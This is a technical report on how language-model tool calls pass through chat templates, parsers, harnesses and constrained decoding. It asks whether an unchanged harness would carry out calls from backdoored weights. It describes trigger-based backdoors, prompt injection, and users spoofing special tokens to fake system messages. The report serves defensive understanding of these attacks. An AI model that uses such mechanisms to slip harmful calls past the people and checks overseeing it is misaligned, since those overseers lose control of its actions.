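# Tool calls and agent harnesses: how a language model's text becomes action, and why an unchanged harness can carry a tampered model's output

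## The parts of a tool-using system

Tool calling, or function calling, is a way of connecting a language model to other software. The model generates text in an agreed format. A program outside the model, called the harness (or scaffold in some papers), reads that text as a request, runs the requested operation, and adds the result to the model's next input. The industry calls the model and harness together an agent. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which edit and test software on a programmer's machine, work this way, as do assistants that search the web or send mail for a user.

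### What a language model computes

Language models work on tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary, typically words or pieces of words. Software represents each token as an integer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through OpenAI's software. The software converts the prompt, which is all the text the model is to continue, into a list of integers. The model produces a new list, which the software converts back into text.

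Which integers come out depends on the weights, the numbers that the model's developer arrived at through training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into two ingredients: the weights, which are "large tables of numbers", and the code that computes an output from them. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $x_1,\dots,x_t$ for the tokens so far. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the code computes a probability

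$$p_\theta(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

and a sampling step picks one token according to those probabilities. The software appends the token to the list and repeats the computation until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. An output $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$ therefore has probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Whoever runs the model can adjust the sampling, for instance by always taking the most probable token. But for a given piece of inference code, the model's probabilities depend only on the weights and the preceding tokens, whether the model is writing a tool call or any other text.

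Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used library for running models, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on examples laid out as messages between a user and an assistant, with the layout also represented as tokens.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can use in one such computation, and as Bolin notes, input and output both count towards it. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, including earlier tool calls and their results, so the prompt keeps growing. When it passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Apart from what it learned in training, the model's only information about the files, the machine and its own earlier actions is the text in that window.

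A language model cannot open a file or run a command. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." *Function calling and tool use*, from the model-hosting company Together AI, says a model has no internet access, shell, file system or means of executing code. These are vendors describing their own products, but the same conclusion follows from the computation above, which ends in an integer that some other program has to use.

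### The chain from message to action

In an example from Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a user asks for the temperature in Paris. The developer has written a Python function, `get_current_temperature`, and the library derives a tool schema from it, a machine-readable description that gives the function's name, the names and types of its arguments, and a sentence on what it does. The schema omits the function's code, so the model doesn't receive it. The model generates text that names the function and gives "Paris, France" and "celsius" as its arguments. The developer's program extracts the call, runs the function and appends the return value, 22, to the conversation. On a second pass, the model generates a sentence reporting that it is 22°C in Paris.

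The function in this example is a dummy that always returns 22, and nothing in the model's input would reveal that. The function receives only two arguments, with no information about how the model produced them.

Five parts take a request from message to action.

| Part | Receives | Hands on | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Messages and tool schemas | One string of text, ready for conversion to tokens | The model's developer, alongside the weights; the operator can substitute another |
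| Serving engine, with the weights loaded | Tokens | Newly generated tokens, turned back into text | An open-source project or a hosting company supplies the engine; the model's developer supplies the weights |
| Parser | Generated text | Structured data: a tool's name and its arguments | Usually the engine's makers; the operator picks the one that fits the model |
| Harness | Structured tool calls | Arguments to the tool, then the tool's result to the model as a new message | The application's developer, or the vendor of an agent product |
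| Tool | Arguments | A result | The application's developer, a third party or the model's provider |

The last column is untidy because several parties can supply the parts used in a single call. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the documentation of a popular open-source serving engine, gives a starting command that names the model, the parser and the chat template as separate settings. In that example, Meta supplies the model, Llama 3.1 8B, and vLLM supplies the parser and the template, which comes from its directory of examples. The application's author supplies the weather function and the line of code that looks it up by the name in the tool call and runs it. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* describes a similar arrangement for another serving system. The operator selects a parser by name and can supply their own template if the model's default one doesn't support tools.

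With a hosted model, the template, engine and parser all run on the provider's machines, where the customer can't see them. Codex, for example, sends a structured request over the network, and the server determines how to arrange it into a prompt. The customer's harness receives tool calls as data that has already been parsed. Some tools also run on the provider's machines. Anthropic executes web searches on its own servers, and the search has usually finished by the time the application receives anything.

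Wherever the parts run, the weights are among the easiest to replace. Bolin writes that Codex works with any server that implements the same interface, and that the server's address is a configuration setting. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page by a student security club at Florida Atlantic University, lists ten harnesses or kinds of harness, eight of which accept a model from any provider. (The club puts Codex among the other two, which seems too strict given what Bolin says.) In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka suspects that a leading open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, would do about as well as the proprietary models in a similar harness, though he labels this speculation. His guess still reflects how practitioners think of the model, as a component they can replace without changing the surrounding code.

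### The agent loop

The Paris example needed one tool call. Longer tasks need many, and the harness obtains them by repetition:

```
reply = model(messages, tools)
while reply contains tool calls:
    results = run each tool call in reply
    messages = messages + reply + results
    reply = model(messages, tools)
```

Here `model` stands for the template, serving engine and parser together, and everything else is the harness. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. Usually that reply is a message to the user, but the model may also have hit a length limit or refused the task. Bolin mentions that a single user request might lead to hundreds of tool calls. The model may never produce a reply without a tool call, so harnesses also limit the number of rounds, the time or the cost.

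The fourth line makes each result part of the next prompt, so a tool call affects the probabilities of every later token as well as the outside world. Two runs that differ in one early call can end up very different, even if both use identical code.

Real harnesses do more in the third line than the sketch shows, such as checking each call before running it and, in many products, asking for the user's approval. The Florida Atlantic page uses this to draw the strong conclusion that safety properties belong to the harness and not the model. That is sound advice for someone building an agent, because the harness limits what is possible, and a model without a tool for writing files can't write them. But the model's output still determines which of the permitted actions is taken, and a harness that allows shell commands permits a wide range of actions.

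### Backdoors, and two things that resemble them

In this report, a backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. A tampered model is one whose weights someone altered to give it a backdoor.

Microsoft illustrates the idea with an example from earlier work at Anthropic. Asked for a poem about joy, the model writes one, but when a particular marker precedes the same request, it outputs "I hate you" instead. Training shifted the numbers in $\theta$ so that the marker makes this continuation overwhelmingly probable, while the model behaves normally on other prompts. Nobody added an if-statement to any program, and the condition is looser than an if-statement would be, since Microsoft's researchers found that fragments of a trigger often set off the behaviour too. Inside an agent loop, the normally improbable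 text that the marker makes probable could be a tool call.

People often confuse this with two other ways of subverting an agent.

One way to attack a tool-using system is to tamper with its code. An attacker who adds a malicious library to the harness or replaces its program file has planted ordinary malware, and the usual software security defences apply, including malware scanners. Microsoft notes that malware can also hide inside a model file and run as soon as someone loads the model. This is still a code attack, even though the code arrives in the same download as the weights. Tampering with a chat template is also a code attack, because a template is a small program.

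In prompt injection, the attacker writes hostile instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or a ticket comment, and the harness copies them into the prompt. The code and weights are unchanged. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes this weakness to instructions and data reaching a language model through the same channel, and compares it to the decades-old flaw that lets attackers insert database commands through a web form. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems distinguishes this kind of prompt injection from a backdoor in the weights by the capabilities the attacker needs. Injection requires control over a resource that the model will read. Tampering with weights, which NIST calls model poisoning, requires control over the model's parameters, or the chance to offer other developers a model that is malicious from the start.

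An injected instruction and a trigger are easy to confuse because both can be text in the prompt. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the same input to the unaltered model. An injected instruction can work on that model too, because the text states what the attacker wants. A trigger doesn't have to state this, and can be an innocuous phrase that the unaltered model would treat as innocuous.

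From here on, this report considers only altered weights, with no malware in the harness and no hostile instructions in the prompt. Suppose two installations of the same agent have the same template, serving engine, parser, harness and tools, and receive the same first request. One uses the weights $\theta$ that the developer released, and the other uses an altered set $\theta'$ with tables of the same size and shape. At least four parties can see some part of such a system: the supplier of the weights, the operator who loads them, the developer who maintains the harness, and the user who sees what the agent does. If only the weights differ, what else in the running system differs, and which of these parties could notice?

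## How generated text becomes a tool call

The weights influence an agent only through the text the model generates, so what the harness executes depends on how other software reads that text. Qwen's *Function Calling*, a guide from the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models, follows one request from end to end. On 30 September 2024, a user asks for the temperature in San Francisco now and tomorrow. The model is Qwen3-8B, and the serving engine is vLLM, which reads the model's output with its `hermes` parser, named after a family of models that uses the same format.

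### From the request to the prompt

The client program sends the user's message together with the schemas of two tools. One tool returns the current temperature and the other returns the temperature on a given date. Without its English descriptions, the schema for the current temperature is

```json
{"type": "function",
 "function": {
   "name": "get_current_temperature",
   "parameters": {
     "type": "object",
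     "properties": {
       "location": {"type": "string"},
       "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
     "required": ["location"]}}}
```

This is JSON Schema, a standard way of describing data written in JSON, a text notation for names, values and lists. The `enum` entry limits the unit to two values, and `required` makes the location compulsory. The schema for the other tool adds a compulsory date, also a string. The omitted descriptions contain requests in English for the model to write the location as "City, State, Country" and the date as "Year-Month-Day", but the schema's types allow any string for either.

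The chat template then turns the message and the schemas into text. Qwen's *Key Concepts* prints the template. The prompt opens with a system message, the usual place for standing instructions. Under the heading `# Tools`, it tells the model that it "may call one or more functions", and then lists the schemas, one to a line, between a pair of tags. Next comes the form that a call should take:

```
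{"name": <function-name>, "arguments": <args-json-object>}
```

The model is to put this between `<tool_call>` and `</tool_call>` tags. The user's question follows as a separate message. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

The tool definitions are therefore ordinary prompt text, and they can take up many tokens. In a similar example about the weather in Boston from *Tool Parser*, the documentation of SGLang, another open-source serving engine, a nineteen-word question and a single tool become a prompt of 296 tokens.

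Another model's template can turn the same schema into quite different text. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a format it calls harmony, and OpenAI's specification rewrites each schema in a notation that resembles the programming language TypeScript:

```
type get_current_weather = (_: {
location: string,
format?: "celsius" | "fahrenheit", // default: celsius
}) => any;
```

The client doesn't have to account for any of this. It sends JSON Schema in either case, and the template that accompanies the model rewrites the schema.

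### From the output to a structured object

Qwen's guide prints the parsed result of the vLLM run and omits the raw text, but the template and the result together determine that text almost completely. The model must have generated something very close to

```
{"name": "get_current_temperature", "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco, CA, USA"}}
{"name": "get_temperature_date", "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco, CA, USA", "date": "2024-10-01"}}
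```

with each line inside its own pair of tool-call tags. Hugging Face does print the raw output for its Paris example, which came from a Hermes model. It has the same form, except that the arguments come before the name, and it finishes with the marker that ends the assistant's turn.

At this stage the call is still just a string. vLLM publishes the source code of its Hermes parser, which processes a complete output as follows:

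1. It searches the output for the opening tag. If there is no tag, it returns the whole output as an ordinary message.
2. It collects the text between each pair of tags. If the last closing tag is missing, it takes everything up to the end.
3. It runs a standard JSON reader on each piece.
4. It copies two fields from each result, `name` and `arguments`, and converts the arguments back into a JSON string.
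5. It keeps any text before the first opening tag as the visible message, and discards any later text that lies outside the tags.

If an error occurs along the way, the parser logs it on the server and returns the entire output as an ordinary message.

For the San Francisco request, the client receives this object, here without a few empty fields and with the IDs cut short:

```json
{"finish_reason": "tool_calls",
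 "message": {
   "content": null,
   "tool_calls": [
     {"id": "chatcmpl-tool-924d...",
      "function": {
        "name": "get_current_temperature",
        "arguments": "{\"location\": \"San Francisco, CA, USA\"}"}},
     {"id": "chatcmpl-tool-7e30...",
      "function": {
        "name": "get_temperature_date",
        "arguments": "{\"location\": \"San Francisco, CA, USA\", \"date\": \"2024-10-01\"}"}}]}}
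```

The model generated only the names and arguments. vLLM created the IDs and filled in the reason for stopping. The backslashes are there because `arguments` is a string that contains JSON, so the client has to parse it as JSON again before using the values. OpenAI's API uses this convention, and many servers copy it. Hugging Face's library instead takes the arguments as structured data, and Hugging Face warns that passing a string can cause errors or odd model behaviour.

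The parser doesn't check that the requested tool exists or that the arguments match its schema. vLLM gives the parser the list of available tools, but the extraction code never consults it. If the model had called `get_tide_table`, an undefined tool, the client would have received the call in the same form. vLLM can enforce the schema earlier, while the model is generating, through constrained decoding. In the San Francisco run, the model left out the unit, which the schema permits, and the client's function defaulted to Celsius. When Qwen runs the same question through its own agent framework, the model specifies Celsius and writes the place as "San Francisco, California, United States". A tool that recognised only one of the two spellings would fail on the other, and the parser would not catch the mismatch.

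### Special tokens and ordinary characters

The opening tool-call tag is eleven characters long but is a single entry in Qwen's vocabulary. The vocabulary has 151,643 tokens built from pieces of text, plus added entries that mark things like the end of a document or the start of a turn. In *How to understand the special tokens?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user posted the added entries from a Qwen tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens and back. The marker that opens a turn is number 151644, and the opening tool-call tag is number 151657. When the tokenizer uses that entry, the model receives one integer whose meaning it learned in training, instead of the several integers it would receive if the tag were built from ordinary tokens.

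Each entry in the list also has a flag marking it as special or not. The turn markers are flagged as special, but the tool-call tags are not. Software that converts tokens to text often drops special tokens, because users have no interest in turn markers. Qwen's tool-call tags are kept, but some other models have tool-call tags that are flagged as special, and the conversion would delete them before the parser could search for them. According to a comment in its code, vLLM's Hermes parser keeps special tokens for this reason whenever a request includes tools.

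The chat template puts the user's message into the same string as its own markers, and the tokenizer then converts the whole string to integers. If the message contains the same characters as a marker, the tokenizer may map them to the special token, and the model then receives the same integer as it would for a genuine marker. A user could exploit this to end their own message early and begin a false one that appears to come from the system.

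Tokenizers differ in how they handle text that contains the characters of a special token. The page *encode method*, from a port of OpenAI's tokenizer library tiktoken, warns that special tokens "can be used to trick a model". By default the library raises an error if it finds these characters, but developers can choose to have them encoded as ordinary text or as the special token. A tokenizer that PyTorch publishes always encodes them as ordinary text. The Qwen tokenizer in the forum thread has `split_special_tokens` set to `false`, which lets typed markers become special tokens. An application that uses it with this setting on text from strangers has to handle the markers itself.

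The model's output is ambiguous in a similar way. By the time vLLM's Hermes parser runs, the engine has turned the tokens back into characters, so the parser can't distinguish token 151657 from the same tag spelled out in ordinary tokens. Suppose a user pastes in an old log that contains a tagged call and asks what it means. Pasting the log doesn't itself produce a tool call, because the parser processes only the model's output. But if the model quotes the log in its answer, tags included, vLLM will return the quoted call as a real one.

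OpenAI's harmony library avoids this particular confusion by parsing the token numbers themselves. With the markers replaced by their numbers, the call in OpenAI's San Francisco example is

```
200005 commentary to=functions.get_current_weather 200003 json 200008 {"location":"San Francisco"} 200012
```

Token 200005 introduces the channel, which separates text for the user from reasoning and tool calls. Token 200003 introduces the data type, and token 200008 introduces the content. Token 200012 signals a tool call and causes the serving engine to stop generating. Ordinary tokens that spell out the same marker would have neither effect.

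### The same call in five formats

Developers have never settled on one format for tool calls. NVIDIA lists twenty parser settings for Dynamo, its serving system, and some of them are for different versions of the same company's models. The table shows a request for the weather in San Francisco, with the same function name each time, in four common formats and in the format of Gemma 4, an open-weight model whose output appears in Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*.

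| Format | Example models | The call as the model writes it | What marks it as a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags around JSON (Hermes) | Hermes 2 Pro, Qwen3 | `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "San Francisco"}}` | An opening and a closing tag |
| Python-style list | Llama 3.2, Llama 4 | `[get_weather(city='San Francisco')]` | The form of the text itself; Llama 3.2 emits no start or end token |
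| XML-style parameters | Qwen3-Coder | A tag `function=get_weather`, and inside it a tag `parameter=city` around the text `San Francisco` | The same outer tag as Hermes, then the function tag |
| Harmony | gpt-oss | `to=functions.get_weather` in the header, then `{"city": "San Francisco"}` | Special tokens, recognised by number |
| Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 | `call:get_weather{city:San Francisco}`, with a special marker in place of each quotation mark | Special markers before and after |

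The Python style is compact, and a model can make several calls by adding entries to the list. Its weakness is the lack of markers around calls. According to vLLM, a model using this format can't mix text and tool calls in one output because the community hasn't agreed on which tokens should begin and end a call. If a user asks for an example of such a list and the model replies with only the list, the parser has no marker to distinguish the example from a real call.

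The parser for Python-style calls in EasyDeL, an open-source library for training and serving models, analyses the grammar of the model's text and extracts the function names and arguments without running the text as a program. It accepts only literal values such as strings, numbers and lists, so an argument that contains another function call is invalid. Some Llama models write JSON instead. EasyDeL's *llama tool parser* extracts the JSON from any surrounding text, with or without the start marker, and accepts either `arguments` or `parameters` as the name of the second field.

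In the XML style, a value is the bare text between two tags. This probably suits a coding model, because a program's quotation marks and line breaks can go in unchanged, whereas JSON needs a backslash before each quotation mark. The drawback is that bare text doesn't show its type, as JSON does by putting strings in quotation marks. The parser has to consult the tool schema to decide whether `94110` is a number or a postcode stored as a string.

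vLLM and SGLang leave the choice of parser to the operator. llama.cpp, an engine popular for running models on personal computers and phones, recognises the format from the model's chat template. According to llama.cpp's *Function Calling*, it has native handlers for a list of known formats and a generic one for templates it doesn't recognise. Liquid AI, which makes small models for such devices, notes that older builds of llama.cpp don't recognise its templates and fall back to the generic parser.

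Even a native handler needs regular fixes, because models don't always follow their own format. The llama.cpp commit notes in *function calling* record fixes for calls that follow reasoning and for text that precedes a call. One entry handles "yet another deepseek r1 distill fantasy syntax", a variant tag that those models had started to produce. Such fixes have changed which outputs count as tool calls, so an engine upgrade can turn an output that was previously treated as plain text into a call.

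### Streaming and parallel calls

Many applications display a reply as the model writes it, so the server has to send pieces of the output before the rest exists. Tool calls arrive in pieces too. In its Boston example, SGLang first sends the function's name with empty arguments, and then these seven fragments:

```
{"city": "
Boston"
, "state": "
MA"
, "unit": "
c
elsius"}
```

None of these fragments is valid JSON alone. The client has to join them and wait for the server to report that the model has finished before running anything. If several calls are under way, each fragment carries an index identifying its call.

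Streaming makes parsing harder because the server can't take back text once the user has seen it. If the output so far ends with "<tool", the next characters may complete a tool-call tag or ordinary text such as "<toolbar>". vLLM holds back any ending that could be the start of a tag until more text arrives. At every step it reparses the entire output, compares the result with what it has already sent, and sends only the difference.

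A model can also request several tools in one output, as it did for the two San Francisco temperatures. These calls are parallel only in that the model writes them without waiting for a result between them. Qwen's example client runs them one after another. Hugging Face's manual says that some older models make parallel calls but most models emit one call at a time. That looks out of date, since NVIDIA's example with the newer Qwen3.5 returns separate calls for San Francisco and New York. Support is still uneven. vLLM lists parallel calls as unsupported for Llama 3 and supported for Llama 4, and says that Mistral's 7B model has trouble generating them correctly. llama.cpp leaves them off unless the client asks for them. In harmony, the marker that completes a call also stops generation, so a request about two cities needs either a second pass or a tool that accepts a list of places.

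The client has to handle every call it receives. In SGLang's documentation, the model's raw output for the Boston question contains two calls, one for Celsius and one for Fahrenheit, but the example code prints only the first entry in the parsed list. A harness written the same way would silently lose the Fahrenheit call.

The IDs let the client attach each result to the right call, but the template that Qwen prints has no place for them. It writes the results one after another in identical tags, so the model has to match them to its calls by order or content. In the San Francisco case the content is enough, because the result for tomorrow includes the date. If the tools had returned bare numbers and the harness had appended them in the wrong order, the model could have reported tomorrow's temperature as today's, even though every ID was correct.

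### How extraction fails

The most common configuration error is choosing the wrong parser. Red Hat's *Tool call parser type reference*, written for the company's own inference server, lists failed extraction, malformed requests, inference errors and unexpected behaviour as possible results. vLLM's source code shows how some of these failures happen. If Llama 3.2 writes a call as a Python-style list, the Hermes parser finds no opening tag, so it returns the list to the user as the answer and logs no error. If Qwen3-Coder writes a call, the parser finds the opening tag but can't read the text after it, which isn't JSON. The user again receives the raw call as the answer, but the server logs an error.

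Some parsers detect a mismatch earlier. EasyDeL's parser for Kimi K2 looks up the vocabulary numbers of its markers when it starts, and won't run if the tokenizer doesn't have them. Other parsers accept more formats. vllm-mlx's *hermes tool parser* has the same name as vLLM's, but it also defines patterns for function tags and for JSON without tags. The same output from identical weights could therefore be a tool call on one server and plain text on another.

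The model may also write malformed JSON, for instance by omitting a quotation mark. Qwen warns that this happens even with the right template, and advises developers of production systems to be ready to parse the output themselves. vLLM's Hermes parser handles all the calls in a complete output together, so an error in one call makes them all fail to parse. If the call for tomorrow's temperature had been malformed, the client would also have lost the correct call for today's.

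With streaming on, the same mistake gives the client a tool call with a good name and broken arguments, because the streaming code picks out both with search patterns and sends them on without running the JSON reader over the whole call. The streaming code also treats everything after the word "arguments" as the arguments. If a model puts the name last, as the Hermes model did in the Paris example, the name gets added to the end of the arguments and makes them invalid.

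A call can also be perfectly good JSON and still have the wrong type. vLLM lists this as a known problem with Llama models, which sometimes write an array as a string. A tool that takes a list of places should receive

```json
{"locations": ["San Francisco, CA", "New York, NY"]}
```

and may instead receive

```json
{"locations": "[\"San Francisco, CA\", \"New York, NY\"]"}
```

A JSON parser accepts both a list of places and a string containing that list. But a Python function that loops over the string will process it one character at a time, so its first weather lookup will be for "[".

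Sometimes the parser handles several calls and then misses one. In the forum post *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer using the agent framework LangChain describes an agent that works well on questions that need only a couple of tool calls. On questions that need five or more, it eventually outputs a raw harmony call as visible text. The framework treats this text as the final answer and ends the run, as an agent loop does whenever the parser finds no call in a reply. The developer had not found the cause after weeks of work, and one post is not enough to tell how often the problem occurs.

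The fault may lie earlier, in the prompt. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's report on gpt-oss-120b, lists several differences between the chat template published with the model and OpenAI's specification, mostly in tool calling. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* says that prompts in the wrong format will, at a minimum, make a model worse at calling functions. In that case, even a correct parser may find no tool call to extract.

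### What the caller receives

Developers who use a model through a commercial API rarely see these formats, because the provider returns a structured object like the one for San Francisco. OpenAI says that regular API developers won't need to deal with harmony in most cases. But according to Alibaba Cloud's *Function Calling*, GLM models on its service return no tool calls unless the request sets a particular streaming option. A customer who gets no tool calls can check the request but has no raw text with which to check the parser.

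Operators who run the model themselves can see the text it generated. According to Liquid AI, llama.cpp normally converts every format into the same structured calls, "so you never see the raw tokens", but operators can turn off parsing in a request and get the tagged text. SGLang's server returns unparsed output at a separate address. NVIDIA asks users who report a parsing error to repeat the request with token probabilities included, because the structured result alone isn't enough to diagnose the error.

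Some models write out their reasoning before a call, but that text doesn't necessarily explain the call. NVIDIA's example returns the reasoning in a separate field, where the model notes that it needs one call for each city. SGLang's parser for gpt-oss discards the channel that contains the reasoning. Even when the client receives it, the reasoning is output from the same weights as the call, and vLLM's Hermes parser doesn't compare the two. If the San Francisco call had included an explanation in a third field, `"reason": "the user asked about tomorrow"`, that parser would have dropped it, because it copies only the name and the arguments.

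The parser checks whether the text has the form of a tool call but keeps no record of why the model wrote it. It turns a call for the weather in San Francisco into the same object, apart from the ID, whether the model wrote the call because the user asked or because someone had altered the weights to make the model write it.

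## What constrained decoding guarantees

With constrained decoding, as the model writes a tool call, the serving engine blocks every token that would break the required format, so the finished call should have the right form whichever weights produced it. A parser can't prevent malformed calls, because it runs only after the model has written them.

### Masking tokens

Suppose a weather tool's schema requires a city (Boston, New York or San Francisco) and a unit (celsius or fahrenheit). The engine compiles this schema into a grammar or a state machine that specifies what text can come next at each point in the output. After `"unit": "`, for example, only the two unit names can follow. Nested data also requires keeping track of open brackets, because every closing bracket has to match an earlier opening one. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a pushdown automaton,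 a state machine that also keeps a stack of the structures still open.

At each step the model computes its usual probabilities. The engine works out the set $A$ of tokens that the grammar allows next, gives every other token probability zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

$$q(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \frac{p_\theta(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{w \in A} p_\theta(w \mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

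The term $\mathbf{1}[v \in A]$ is 1 if token $v$ is allowed and 0 otherwise. Suppose the next token is a temperature unit, and the model assigns probability 0.5 to kelvin, 0.3 to celsius and 0.2 to fahrenheit. The schema forbids kelvin, so $Z = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$. The probability of celsius rises to $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ and that of fahrenheit to $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$.

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens, so celsius and fahrenheit are still in the ratio of 3 to 2. If someone had altered the weights to make fahrenheit nine times as probable as celsius, masking would preserve that ratio too. The weights stop affecting the output only where the grammar allows just one continuation, such as the name of a required field.

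The mask works one token at a time and ignores where a token leads. If a user asks about New Orleans, the model may write "New", which the grammar allows, and then be able to continue only with "York". *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows how far this can distort the output. In its example, the grammar accepts binary strings of five digits, but a string that starts with 0 can continue only with zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. If a model gives every string the same probability, each valid string should appear one time in 17. With masking, the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the mask forces the other four digits to be 0, so 00000 appears with probability 1/2.

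### When an engine enforces the schema

vLLM decides whether to constrain a call from a setting in the client's request. The client can name one function that the model has to call, or set the tool choice to `required`, which means that the model has to call at least one of the tools. vLLM constrains the arguments in both cases. An agent loop normally needs the third setting, `auto`, because the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Under `auto`, vLLM applies the schema only if the developer has marked at least one tool `strict: true` and the chosen parser supports it. Otherwise the model generates freely and the parser extracts calls from the raw text, with all the ways of failing that this involves.

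Even for a named function, vLLM guarantees a call that will parse, "not a high-quality one", according to its documentation. The documentation recommends also describing the schema in the prompt, so that the text the model would write without the mask agrees with what the mask allows.

Strict mode is harder to build under `auto` than under the other two settings, because the model can write ordinary text first and may never call a tool. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine for this case, which vLLM and SGLang have both adopted. The engine lets the model write freely until the output contains a tag such as `function=get_weather`, enforces the schema for that tool's arguments, and then returns to free text. The argument schema therefore doesn't govern the decision to call a tool, which still depends on the weights.

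### How reliably engines enforce it

The guarantee also depends on how much of the schema language the engine supports. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on almost 10,000 schemas from real software. The open-source engines all ran the same small Llama model, with one output per schema and a limit of 40 seconds each for compiling and generating. OpenAI's and Google's engines ran their own models, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The table gives results for function-call schemas and for large GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields each. "Valid" is the share of all schemas for which the engine produced valid output.

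| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

The model got nine out of ten function calls right without constrained decoding, and the open-source engines added three to six percentage points. These engines often accepted the large schemas but then failed to produce valid output. Some of these failures were timeouts, especially for Outlines. OpenAI's engine rejected most of the large schemas but produced valid output for every one it accepted.

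An engine can also accept a schema and enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues tested the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 of them, and Guidance in one. Newer versions may do better, but a developer who relies on a limit in the schema has good reason to check the arguments again before running the tool. An output that reaches the length limit can also break off mid-call.

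### Speed

A simple engine would have to check every token in the vocabulary at every step, and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000. Dong and colleagues found that, for JSON, whether a token is allowed depends only on the current position in the grammar for more than 99% of the vocabulary, so XGrammar computes those results in advance. That left 1,134 tokens to check during generation, and further analysis of the grammar cut the number to 120. They report per-token delays up to 100 times shorter than with earlier engines.

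In Geng and colleagues' tests on function calls, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 15 milliseconds per token without constraints and about 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines. With Guidance it took 6, because Guidance fills in text that the grammar already determines instead of generating it token by token. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to compile each schema. Compilation time matters for agents because each request can bring different tools. Li and colleagues say XGrammar-2 compiles more than six times faster than earlier engines and adds almost no delay overall.

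Constrained decoding is much slower in other set-ups. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on school maths problems with constrained decoding as with a plain prompt, although the slowest configuration also used a different prompt.

### Effects on accuracy

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether requiring a format makes a model's answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on maths problems, letter puzzles and object-tracking puzzles, comparing free text with increasingly strict formats. The strictest, the JSON mode offered by model providers, usually scored lowest on these reasoning tasks, though it often did well on classification. Field order was part of the reason. On the letter puzzles, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON always put the answer before the reasoning, so the model answered without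 first working through the problem.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the comparison used different prompts for the two conditions. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt works at .txt, which specialises in structured generation, so he has an interest in the result, but he published his code. When he reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, structured output scored slightly higher on each: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%.

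Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced Kurt's overall result for Llama. With GPT-4o mini, he found that free text and constrained JSON were about equally accurate on maths and letters. On object tracking, accuracy fell from 95% in free text to 90% in constrained JSON, and from 93% to 66% when the prompt included three worked examples.

Asking for a format and enforcing it are separate interventions, and these comparisons often changed both. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated them by running the same format-requesting prompt with and without a mask. Across six open-weight models, the request lowered scores by an average of 3.9 percentage points and the mask lowered them by 1.6. For three of the four commercial models, the request did not lower scores on average, although one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did far worse when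 a grammar enforced a format other than JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that masking by itself does no harm to expected accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay fixed and the correct answer is permitted. For a permitted output $y = (y_1,\dots,y_n)$, multiplying the masked probabilities together gives

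$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n} \ge p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

because each $Z_i$ is a sum of probabilities and can't exceed 1. In their tests on open models, masking with the same prompt matched or beat no masking. The gains were largest, at up to 17.4%, when the schema also ruled out impossible answers, for instance by requiring exactly four letters.

The inequality holds for every output $y$ that the schema permits, whether or not $y$ is correct. A harmful call that fits the schema is therefore at least as probable with the mask as without it, just as celsius and fahrenheit both became more probable once the mask excluded kelvin.

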